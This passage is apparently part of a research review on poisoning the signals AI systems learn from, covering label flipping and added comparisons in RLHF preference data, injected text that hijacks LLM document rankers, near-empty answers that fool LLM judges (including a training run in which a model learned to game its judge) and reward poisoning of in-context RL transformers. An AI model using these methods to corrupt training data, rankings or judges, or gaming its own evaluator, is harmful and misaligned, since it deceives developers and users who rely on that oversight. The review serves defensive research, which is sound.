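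Later theory explains why disparity is a good guide. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simple model that describes each response by a list of features, $\psi$. Flipping the label on a pair changes the training gradient by

$$\Delta g = c\,(\psi_{\text{winner}} - \psi_{\text{loser}}),$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. The change does not depend on what the model has learned so far, so an attacker can work out the effect of every flip in advance and look for a set that adds up to the desired push. In these terms, RankPoison's third step looks for differences that are large in the direction of length, and its filter removes those that also point towards harm.

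Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, showed that an existing label-flipping attack can be reworked to achieve the same effect with fewer flips. If the reward model has few features and the dataset has many pairs, many different sets of flips have the same combined effect, and the attacker can choose the one with the fewest flips. Their guarantee assumes that an attacker can shift the probability of each label by any fraction, whereas a real annotator flips whole labels, but the method also reduced the number of flips in their experiments.

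### Planting content through added comparisons and votes

An attacker who can add comparisons has more freedom than one who can only flip them. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite good answers to praise or criticise a chosen target, such as Coca Cola or refugees. They then added comparisons in which these answers won, or in which answers with the opposite sentiment lost. On one dataset, adding pairs equal to 4.6% of the original number raised how often the reward model preferred the planted answer to the original good one from 22% to 88% on average. On another, adding 1% raised it from 65% to 90%, though this result is less dramatic than it looks because the clean reward model already favoured the planted answers. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall in either case.

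The next stage of training amplified the effect. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one that the reward model scored highest. In most of the experiments, one round of this training doubled how often the wanted content appeared.

Models differ widely in how easily they pick up such content. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 open models mention a brand or political topic when a prompt ended with "What do you think?". Mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Model size did not reliably predict the effect. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 8 points in the smallest, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the larger of the Yi-1.5 models was more resistant than the smaller.

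A second attack in *PoisonBench* also used a trigger phrase, but swapped winners and losers in 5% of pairs, favouring pairs of similar overall quality much as RankPoison's filter does. When the trigger was present, an automated helpfulness score fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by at most 12. Fu and colleagues also tried a variant of DPO designed to tolerate random label errors, but it barely reduced the attack's average effect, from 30.0 points with ordinary DPO to 28.6. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still describes defences against flips aimed at a particular target as a gap in the literature, and proposes training methods to fill it.

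The coin-flip attack by Hillel and colleagues needs the least access, because an ordinary user can carry it out with prompts and votes. Using only these, the researchers raised the rate at which the model chose a falsehood about an invented animal from 5% to 51% on two-option questions. The rate reached 65% when the attack prompt also contained the question they later asked. The coin flip makes the model about equally likely to give either answer, which is when a vote can shift it most.

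The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. A theorem cited in the DPO analysis by Yang and colleagues seems to conflict with this result, since it implies that the number of pairs an attacker must inject grows in proportion to the dataset. They can both be true because the theorem concerns forcing a model into a chosen policy, while ordinary votes about cooking or homework do little to contradict one false claim about the stock market.

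These percentages overstate how often the model would produce the planted content unprompted. Its open-ended answers about the invented animal and the financial news mostly reverted to what it had learned earlier. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of these answers gave the planted content. Insecure code appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely. Most of the results come from KTO, a training method that uses single up or down votes. With DPO, another training method, the planted answer appeared in about 11% of two-option trials. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but the effect is much weaker.

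### Rankings that a language model makes at run time

Some search systems use a language model to rank documents. A fast program finds perhaps a hundred candidates, and the model reorders them by relevance to the query. In a pairwise design, the model compares two documents at a time. In a setwise design, it picks the best from a small group, and in a listwise design, it writes out the whole order. Anyone who controls one of the documents can add text addressed to the model.

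In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of planted text. One gives the model a new task of picking the document that contains a certain marker. The other keeps the task but changes the criterion so that the marked document counts as the most relevant. Both are injected instructions rather than false feedback, but they produce a false ranking.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiments and got broadly similar results. They planted the text in documents that a model had passed over and counted how often those documents then came first. The table gives some of their success rates on a set of web searches, with the text placed at the end of the document.

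| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | no valid output |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
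| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

(The table omits the new-task attack on listwise rankers, because Yin and colleagues found an error in its original wording and left the corrected version out of their later comparisons.)

Larger models were usually easier to hijack, perhaps because they follow instructions better, but there were exceptions. The pairwise new-criterion attack succeeded 75% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 3% of the time on the next size up. When Qian and colleagues tested real web pages, ten per query, the planted text moved a page by up to 4.7 places on average with Llama-3-8B but by no more than 2.3 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

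The Flan-T5 models stood out for resisting the attacks. Yin and colleagues think their encoder-decoder design protects them. In this design, one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Without an attack, Flan-T5-XL ranked documents as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, so poor ranking ability alone doesn't explain its resistance. But the evidence comes from two models of one family, neither above 3 billion parameters, and their training also differed from that of the other models, so the design may not be the only cause. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, was as easy to hijack as an ordinary model of similar size.

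Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to a full search system, using a standard score for the top ten results that runs from 0 to 1. The attacks cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.29. The keyword search that supplied the candidates scored 0.51, so under attack the language model's reranking made the results worse. This test planted text in every irrelevant document among the top hundred, which Yin and colleagues say a real attacker could rarely do. The success rates in the table are more relevant to someone who controls a single page, although they come from groups of only two to four documents.

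### Judges that pass an empty answer

A judge can also go wrong without any planted instruction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by accident while training a model with another model as its judge. The judge received a question, a correct reference answer and the trained model's response, and had to check whether the response matched the reference. Training collapsed when the model learned to write little more than an opening such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting.

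The team then tested a range of judges on ten nearly empty responses, including a colon, a blank space and a few stock openings. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama-3-70B passed these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 passed them less than 1% of the time, although o1 passed one opening in 11% of cases on a different set of questions. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

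The team retrained the judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut to its first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained judges passed almost none of the empty responses, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders. This fix covers only one known weakness, so an attacker would look for others.

### From a corrupted ranking to a second model

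Suppose several agents write drafts, a judge ranks them, and the system puts the ranking in the agents' prompts for the next round. One draft contains text that its agent copied from a planted web page. The attack works only if the judge ranks that draft too high and the agents learn from the ranking.

The evidence for the first step is strong. The ranking experiments used documents instead of drafts, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, lists an injection attack that makes a judge select the attacker's chosen response. One planted draft can also corrupt many comparisons. Twenty drafts form 190 pairs, and each draft appears in 19 of them, so if the worst draft wins every comparison, 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order. In the worked examples for the transformer proof, moving the worst response to first place did more harm than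 swapping two neighbours.

Neither study of document rankers passed a corrupted ranking to another model. It is well established that false rankings can change a model's weights, as RankPoison and *Best-of-Venom* show. The failed training run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* comes closest to the whole chain, since a bad response fooled a judge and the judge's verdicts then taught a model to produce more like it. But that model learned through its weights, and for learning within a prompt, the tests of the transformer theory used random noise in the rewards, not a judge that an attacker had steered.

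Would it pay to choose flips by disparity in a prompt, where nobody trains a reward model? The transformer construction suggests that it would. Subtracting its step for a true label from its step for a swapped one gives the effect of the swap, where $\eta$ is the step size and $y_1$ the better response:

$$2\eta\,(y_2 - y_1).$$

The current prediction drops out of the formula, just as the model's current state did for DPO, so the effect of a swap depends only on the distance between the two responses. With $\eta = 0.1$, swapping the responses 1 and −1 changes the outcome by 0.4, while swapping 1 and 0.8 changes it by 0.04. An attacker who can flip only one pair should therefore choose the one that differs most in the trait they want to promote. Even a prompt with five or ten suitable pairs offers a choice similar to RankPoison's, which flipped about one in five of the pairs that survived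 its filter.

The filter is harder to transfer to prompts with numerical rewards. In training data, a label records only which response won, so flipping a near-tie counts as much as flipping any other pair. In a prompt with scores, swapping a near-tie would barely affect a network that doesn't separate close scores sharply. The filter would then remove the effective flips and leave mostly near-ties. This problem doesn't arise if the prompt gives only a ranking.

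Prompt attacks lack two other advantages of attacking training data. The reduction in label flips that Kusaka and colleagues found depends on having many more pairs than features, but twenty comparisons of long texts provide far fewer pairs than features. A prompt also has no later stage of training to amplify a small bias, unless the system feeds its own output back for several rounds. Disparity should still be the best way to choose among the available flips, at least for a model that learns from the ranking roughly as the theory describes, but none of these studies tested it in a prompt. The choice of flips would make no difference to a general chatbot that ignores the ranking.

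## Poisoned rewards against a transformer trained to learn from rewards

A general chatbot may ignore the rewards in its prompt, but a network trained only to learn from rewards must rely on them. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. In the in-context form, the model's choices improve as its context window fills with its own past actions and their rewards. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this in-context improvement. In *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) falsified the rewards such a model read, then trained it to choose well despite them. The final version, with some revised results, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*.

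### Bandits, regret and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Their main test problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. Trying an unfamiliar arm gives information but may yield a lower reward, while staying with the best arm so far gives little information about the others. A system that uses user ratings to learn which supplier to recommend has much the same problem.

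Regret measures how much reward the player has lost by not always choosing the best arm. If $\mu_a$ is the true average of arm $a$, $a^*$ is the best arm and $a_t$ is the player's choice at step $t$, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu_{a^*}-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

With two arms whose average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.3 to the regret, so 500 such pulls give a regret of 150. The formula uses true averages even when the player observes false rewards. Niss and Tewari (2019) explain in *What You See May Not Be What You Get* that an attacker could otherwise inflate the observed rewards until the regret was negative, however badly the player was doing.

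Two standard algorithms serve as baselines. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Upper confidence bound (UCB) takes each arm's average reward so far, adds a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less, and pulls the arm with the highest total.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns its own rule from examples. It comes from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They generated many five-armed bandits, with true averages between 0 and 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. For each bandit they recorded up to 500 pulls and labelled the record with the best arm, which they knew because they had drawn the averages themselves. A GPT-2-style network then learned to predict the label $a^*$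 from the first $j$ pulls, $D_j$, for every $j$, by minimising

$$-\log M(a^* \mid D_j),$$

where $M$ is the probability that the network gives to the right arm.

On a new bandit, the context window starts empty. At each step, the model gives each arm a probability, and the program draws an arm from these probabilities and adds the pull and its reward to the context window. Early on, the probabilities are spread across the arms, so the model explores without being trained to. Its regret matched that of Thompson sampling and UCB.

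### What the attacker can do

Sasnauskas and colleagues used a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964 to study averages of partly corrupted samples. At each step the environment produces a true reward $\bar r$, but the model observes

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} r^\dagger & \text{with probability } \varepsilon,\\ \bar r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r^\dagger$ is the attacker's reward and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate. Chance decides which rewards the attacker can falsify. Niss and Tewari allow a stronger attacker, who picks the rewards to falsify but may never control more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of any arm's rewards.

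A non-adaptive attacker has one fixed number for each arm and adds it to that arm's reward whenever it gets the chance. Suppose that it subtracts 1 from the arm worth 0.8, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The rewards for that arm then average

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times (-0.2) = 0.4,$$

so the arm looks worse than the one worth 0.5. A player that trusts averages switches to the worse arm, and from then on it rarely collects the true rewards that might change its mind.

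The attacker's budget $B$ limits the size of the shifts. If $\phi_i$ is the shift for arm $i$, the attacker incurs a steep penalty when $\sqrt{\phi_1^2 + \dots + \phi_5^2}$ exceeds $B$. Most of the experiments used a budget of 3, which allows a shift of 3 on one arm or about 1.3 on each of the five. This budget is large, since the true averages differ by less than 1.

An adaptive attacker is a second transformer that reads the history of the model's choices and their true rewards, and can use it to choose each false reward. For example, it could leave an arm's rewards unchanged until the model starts to favour that arm.

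### Training the model and its attackers together

The defence is adversarial training, in which a model practises against an attacker that is learning too. Sasnauskas and colleagues started with an ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer and 200 bandits, each with its own attacker. One round went as follows:

1. The model makes 500 pulls in every bandit, starting from an empty context window. The attackers falsify a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards before the model reads them. The program saves a corrupted record and a clean one.
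2. Each attacker learns from the clean record by REINFORCE, the basic reward-learning algorithm that Kaneko and Baldwin reproduced in an attention layer. It does better when the model's true rewards fall, minus any penalty for exceeding the budget.
3. The model learns from the corrupted record. As in its original training, the target is the arm that is truly best, so it learns to get from false rewards to right answers.

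The program then repeats the round with the updated model and attackers. The model's regret rose sharply in the first rounds, then fell as it learned to recover. Twenty rounds took about 24 minutes on one data-centre processor, after 3.4 hours of ordinary training. The network has only about 50,000 weights in four layers, whereas a small language model has billions. The researchers tested each model against attackers from other runs of the experiment, not the ones it had trained with.

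### Regret under attack

The table gives average regret over 500 pulls with 40% of the rewards open to attack. In the column for fixed attackers, each method faces an attacker trained against it, except the transformer trained on adaptive attackers, which faces one trained against the transformer trained on fixed attackers. The last column uses a single type of adaptive attacker, trained against the transformer. For comparison, pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

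| Method | True rewards | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 9 | 94 | 90 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10 | 93 | 91 |
| UCB | 16 | 89 | 94 |
| UCB with trimmed means | 16 | 82 | 85 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 12 | 60 | 98 |
| The same, trained on fixed attackers | 13 | 24 | 88 |
| The same, trained on adaptive attackers | 21 | 38 | 37 |

Against fixed attackers, adversarial training cut the transformer's regret from 60 to 24, but it raised regret on true rewards by about one point. Against attackers that had trained on other methods, the adversarially trained model's regret was about 30 at most. Training only on random shifts was less effective, giving a regret of 40 against attackers aimed at the ordinary transformer, compared with 24 after training on learned attackers.

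Lower contamination rates did less damage. Thompson sampling had a regret of 27 at a 10% rate and 52 at 20% against an attacker trained on it. The adversarially trained models had regrets of 14 and 19.

These comparisons were fair to the older methods. Robust Thompson sampling, which Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) introduced in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, has a setting for the expected amount of corruption. Both recommended values made it perform worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, so Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned the setting and reported the best result. Xu and colleagues prove that the method's regret is near-optimal under any attack. A regret of 93 is compatible with that proof because the best achievable regret grows with the amount of corruption, which was large here.

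### Why trimming fails

The trimmed-mean method is the one that might have been expected to work, since it discards wildly false rewards. Niss and Tewari drop the highest and lowest fraction $\alpha$ of each arm's rewards and use the average of the rest in place of UCB's ordinary average. Sasnauskas and colleagues had to fix the method before testing it, because the original gave an arm a score near zero when trimming left no rewards to average. The original had a regret of around 80 even on true rewards.

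At a contamination rate of 10%, the repaired method helped. Its regret was about 20, compared with 27 for Thompson sampling. At 40%, it must discard the top 40% and the bottom 40% of the rewards, leaving only the middle fifth.

In the two-armed example, the attacker subtracts 1 from 40% of the rewards for the arm worth 0.8. Trimming removes the bottom 40% of that arm's rewards, which includes most of the false ones, but it also removes the top 40%, which are almost all true. The remaining rewards come mainly from the lower end of the true ones, and with a noise level of 0.3 they average about 0.50. If the attacker also adds 1 to 40% of the rewards for the arm worth 0.5, that arm's trimmed mean rises to about 0.80. The estimates for the two arms are then swapped, and the attacker has used less than half of its budget of 3.

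Niss and Tewari's theorem does not rule this out. It bounds the error of the trimmed mean by a sum that includes the term

$$\frac{4\alpha\,\sigma\sqrt{6\log t}}{1-2\alpha},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $t$ is the number of steps. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $t = 500$, this term is about 0.9 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and nearly 15 for $\alpha = 0.4$. The bound is true but useless when all the averages lie between 0 and 1, and the paper promises low regret only for small enough contamination.

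The paper also offers an alternative, the shorth mean, which averages the tightest cluster that contains a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the rewards. Niss and Tewari expect it to do better when the false rewards are all biased in the same direction but not extreme, as they are here. Its guarantee holds only up to a contamination rate of one third, and Sasnauskas and colleagues ran their tests with the trimmed mean, which they found worked best in practice. The trimmed mean's weakness against false rewards like these matters wherever a system trims scores before combining them.

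### What the trained model may have learned

The trained model has an advantage that no general-purpose algorithm has, because it has practised on thousands of records from the same kind of bandit and the same kind of attacker. Lee and colleagues proved that a Decision-Pretrained Transformer that fitted its training data perfectly would act exactly like posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. It would choose each arm with the probability that this arm is best, given the record. Applied to corrupted records, the same reasoning gives a model that chooses arm $a$ with probability

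$$P(a^* = a \mid D^\dagger),$$

where $D^\dagger$ is the corrupted record and the probability takes account of how attackers usually behave.

A model like that could use evidence that is lost when rewards are averaged. If an arm's rewards form two clusters, the bigger cluster probably contains the true rewards. A reward of −1.2 is almost impossible in this problem without tampering, so the model can safely ignore it. And since attackers usually want to make the best arm look bad, an arm with signs of tampering may well be the best one.

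Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test this explanation, but two of their results fit it. First, adversarial training gained almost nothing when the attacker had a budget of 1. The trained model had a regret of 29, against 30 for Thompson sampling and 32 for the ordinary transformer. Small shifts are hard to tell from noise, so they provide less evidence of tampering. Training against these weak attackers still helped against attackers with a budget of 3, where the model's regret was only 29. Second, the trained model lost its lead when the shifts were random instead of chosen, with a regret of just under 40, compared with 34 for Thompson sampling and 32 for the trimmed-mean method. Random shifts fall on good and bad arms alike, so a model that had learned to treat tampering as a sign of quality would misjudge them. An earlier version of the paper reported a much bigger gap, 45 against 19,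 but the random attack in the final version seems to be stronger, since it harms the simple methods far more.

Recent evidence suggests that the theory is only approximately right. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Decision-Pretrained Transformers pairs of records that a posterior sampler would treat as equivalent. One test sorted the pulls by reward, and another replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had nearly the same average. The model's choices shifted systematically in every test. The problem persisted even when the network was designed to be insensitive to order.

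Each of these tests used 5,000 bandits, enough to detect very small differences, and one variant of the model failed them even though its regret was almost the same as that of Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues also worked only with rewards that had not been tampered with. Under attack, a good learner should not treat two records as equivalent just because their averages match, since the spread of the rewards may reveal the tampering.

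### Attackers that adapt

The model trained on fixed attackers had a regret of 88 against an adaptive attacker, hardly better than the untreated model's 98 and slightly worse than the trimmed-mean method's 85. It had learned to undo a constant shift, and the adaptive attacker doesn't make constant shifts. *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that most in-context reinforcement learning models learn an approximate form of Bayesian inference that suits their training data, and do badly when the records they read later look different.

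Training on adaptive attackers brought the regret down to 37. Against fixed attackers, the resulting model had a regret of 38, clearly worse than the specialised model's 24. Its regret on true rewards also rose to 21, more than twice that of Thompson sampling, though this figure varied a lot between runs. A developer who trains for broader protection because they don't know what kind of attack to expect therefore gets a model that performs worse even when no attack comes. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of attackers and contamination rates, which might reduce this loss of performance, but they did not try it.

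Adaptive attackers also need fewer false rewards. At a contamination rate of 10%, an adaptive attacker trained against Thompson sampling raised that algorithm's regret to 91, about the level a fixed attacker reached at 40%. The results varied widely, with a margin of error of 29, but a defender who tested only fixed shifts and concluded that a 10% rate was safe would be badly wrong. The model trained on adaptive attackers at that rate had a regret of about 22.

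### Structured bandits, mazes and images

In a linear bandit, each arm has a known or learnable list of features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ from task to task. Sasnauskas and colleagues used ten arms with two features each, so the averages of all ten arms depend on two unknown numbers. At a contamination rate of 40%, attackers raised the ordinary transformer's regret from 3 to 71. The regret of a robust version of LinUCB, an algorithm designed for linear bandits, rose from 3 to 35. The adversarially trained transformer's regret was about 2.5 under attack, no worse than its 3.9 on true rewards.

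This is the most impressive result in the paper, probably in large part because of the structure of the problem. If two numbers determine the average rewards of all ten arms, each arm's rewards are evidence about the others', and shifting one arm's rewards makes them inconsistent with the rest. The features were the same in every task, so the transformer could learn them during training. Hand-designed methods are still improving, and *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) offers a newer one that the comparison did not include.

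The advantage was smaller in problems where the model moves around. In a 5-by-5 grid, one hidden goal gave a reward of 1 per step and another gave 2, and the attacker could add or subtract 1 depending on the position and the move. Higher scores are better here. The ordinary transformer scored 307 per episode with true rewards and 144 under an attack trained against it, while the adversarially trained one scored 267 and 242. Natural policy gradient, a conventional algorithm that changes its weights as it learns, was nearly as robust, scoring 242 and 229. But it needed 100 episodes of practice in every new grid, while the transformer usually worked out the task after a few interactions.

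One attack in the grid changed a true reward of 2 to 3. The model's original training had never included a reward of 3, and when one appeared, the model moved to a low-reward location and stayed there. After one more round of training, the same attack no longer affected it. An attacker can therefore do harm by making the best option look too good, as well as by making it look bad.

The published version adds a test with images, in which the model moves through a simulated room and must find the right coloured box. When each model faced an attack trained against it, the ordinary transformer earned 70 and the adversarially trained one earned 105. With true rewards, they earned 110 and 113. The margins of error were as large as 24, so the results support the general pattern but are weak evidence of how large the benefit is.

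### The need for known right answers

Adversarial training requires knowing the best action for every training task. That is easy in a bandit problem where the researchers sampled the average rewards themselves. Lee and colleagues found that actions from another trained model worked nearly as well, but Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that such a model may not be available when rewards are poisoned.

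The defence weakened when some of its training examples were suboptimal. At a contamination rate of 10%, against an attacker trained on Thompson sampling, its regret was 14 when all the examples were correct, 21 when 10% were suboptimal, 26 at 20% and 32 at 30%. Thompson sampling, which has no defence, had a regret of 28 against this attacker, so the defence did worse than no defence with 30% of its examples suboptimal.

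For a language model, the equivalent of the best arm would be the truly best response to each request, but open-ended requests have no answer key. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, notes that optimal labels are rarely available at scale even in ordinary reinforcement learning. It describes several methods that learn from imperfect records instead. It says these methods help only if the context shows which behaviour was suboptimal, but poisoned rewards hide that information.

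One such method, from *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), trains the transformer to estimate the value of each action from rewards and their consequences, so it depends less on the quality of the recorded actions. But because the training target comes from rewards, false rewards in the training data would corrupt it. A developer who used this method against poisoning would not need to know the best actions, but would still need true rewards for training.

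There may be ways to make a model robust that take less computation. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* adds adversarial variations of the training environments to the data, which avoids the heavy computation and pessimism of training for the worst case. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* proves that a one-layer linear transformer, trained adversarially on many classification tasks, can be robust on new ones without further adversarial training. The first paper deals with disturbances in the environment and the second with classification, so neither shows what would happen with poisoned rewards.

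Sasnauskas and colleagues have shown that a transformer can learn a rule for learning that withstands false rewards, without any change to its weights during the attack. The transformer learned this rule from thousands of corrupted records labeled with the right answers. General language models are trained mostly to predict text, so there is little reason to assume that they have learned the same rule.

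## Flipped rewards shown to general language models

A general language model can improve over repeated attempts at a task without using its rewards, because the earlier attempts in its context window may help by themselves. If most of the improvement comes from those attempts, someone who falsifies the rewards gains little. Researchers disagree about how much the rewards matter, and few have tested this by showing a model false ones.

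### Learning from right and wrong answers

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* that ordinary language models do learn from rewards. In their hardest tests, a model sorts users' queries by intent, with 77 possible labels in the Banking77 dataset (such as "declined transfer") and 150 in CLINC150. The prompt never lists the labels. After each answer, the program adds written feedback on whether the model was right, without giving the correct label. This continues for 10,000 queries, and the team measures accuracy on 500 others.

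With every past answer in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17% to 10%. The program then kept only answers with positive verdicts and gave each a 10% chance of appearing in any one prompt. This varied the prompts, which was meant to lead the model to try more labels. Accuracy rose to 66% on Banking77, and from 25% to 81% on CLINC150. With as many correctly labelled examples as would fit in the prompt, the model reached 85% on Banking77 and 94% on CLINC150.

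The team also varied the verdicts while keeping the random selection.

| Past answers in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| All, without verdicts | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All, every verdict inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| All, 10% of verdicts inverted | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All, true verdicts | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Only wrong answers, true verdicts | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Only right answers, true verdicts | 66.0% | 81.4% |

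Inverting every verdict lowered the model's score by 18 points on one task and 13 on the other, so the verdicts clearly affected its answers. Inverting 10% of them lowered the score by 6 points on Banking77 and did not lower it on CLINC150. But the past answers also helped on their own. Monea and colleagues call the gains with missing or inverted verdicts negligible, but by these figures they were about 40% to 60% of the gain with true verdicts.

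Hiding the wrong answers worked best. In that version, the program uses the verdicts to choose examples, and the model only has to imitate them. The study's strongest evidence, a test with meaningless labels such as "label_1042" that the model could not guess from the words, also used this filter. Llama's accuracy on Banking77 rose from 2% to 45% with the filter, and models did not improve at all without rewards. However, with no rewards to filter by, nearly all the answers in the prompt would have been wrong. The rewards were essential, but the filter may account for most of the improvement.

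### Fifty attempts at the same problem

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) give the model feedback as numbers instead of words. The model attempts the same problem repeatedly, and each prompt contains its earlier attempts, including the failures, with their rewards. The instructions alternate between asking for a completely different attempt and asking for one with a higher reward.

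In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With rewards in its prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% for 50 independent attempts and 47% for Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises its own answers in words. GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself by grading each step of a solution from 0 to 3. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best scores averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts.

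Earlier attempts evidently help, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rewards. To test that effect, Song and colleagues ran five ablations and found that performance dropped when rewards were missing. The ablation they emphasize showed no rewards and always asked for a different answer, so it also lacked the instruction to build on what had worked. Another set every reward to zero, which labels every attempt a failure, but none of the five reversed the rewards.

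In a more convincing experiment, GPT-4.1 mini saw only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. Independent attempts soon stopped improving, while the version that saw rewards kept improving for 200 rounds. Longer abstracts tend to score higher on this measure, so the model may have partly learned to write more. Still, it could hardly have memorized the real abstracts, and the rewards were its only source of information about their wording.

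In Qwen3-32B, attention to a response correlated with its reward in 597 of 2,048 attention heads (29%), compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to the successes and others more to the failures. This shows that the model distinguishes good responses from bad ones, though it may do so partly from their text.

### True, flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon and colleagues ran the test that *Reward Is Enough* lacks. Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each of 40 short Python problems from each of two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes. It also made ten attempts at each of 40 ScienceWorld tasks. The prompt contained trajectories, meaning records of single attempts: a program, or a sequence of actions and observations. The researchers compared four conditions:

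- true rewards
- flipped rewards, $r_{\max} + r_{\min} - r$, so that a program that passed 90% of the tests might get 0.1
- random rewards, drawn from the rewards that the tasks actually produced
- no rewards, only the trajectories

True, flipped, random and missing rewards all led to better results than independent attempts on every benchmark. On the coding problems, flipped rewards gave slightly worse results than true ones, but their curve stayed closer to the true-reward curve than to the curve for independent attempts. Random and missing rewards matched true ones to within the variation between runs.

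These averages don't rule out a moderate effect. On MBPP+, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of true over random rewards runs from −0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means passing every test. On HumanEval+, the interval for the advantage of true over missing rewards reaches 0.13. The paper gives no interval for flipped rewards, which matter most for an attack.

The attempts could also differ between conditions, since each attempt depended on what came before it. A second experiment therefore gave every condition the same five attempts and changed only the rewards. It covered six models and 30 problems from each coding benchmark, or 360 pairs of a model and a problem. In 213 pairs, the model did no better after seeing the attempts with true rewards than it did without seeing any attempts. In 133, it improved but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards. It improved and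 did best with true rewards in only 14 pairs.

The figure of 14 is limited evidence of whether rewards matter. If rewards made no difference and ties never happened, true rewards would beat both false versions in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or about 49. The real number is far lower, probably because ties were common and the researchers counted them as insensitivity to the reward. The test can't reveal an effect when a model solves a problem perfectly in every condition.

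### What makes a model repeat an attempt

The same team then measured replay, meaning how often the model reproduces an attempt from its prompt. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten stored programs for a problem, generated 500 new programs in each condition, and counted how many had the same structure as a target, which was either the worst or the best of the ten.

| Condition | Reuse of the worst attempt | Reuse of the best attempt |
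|---|---|---|
| No stored attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Stored attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Target's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, target first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| True rewards, target last | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, five extra copies of target | 3.5% | 22.8% |

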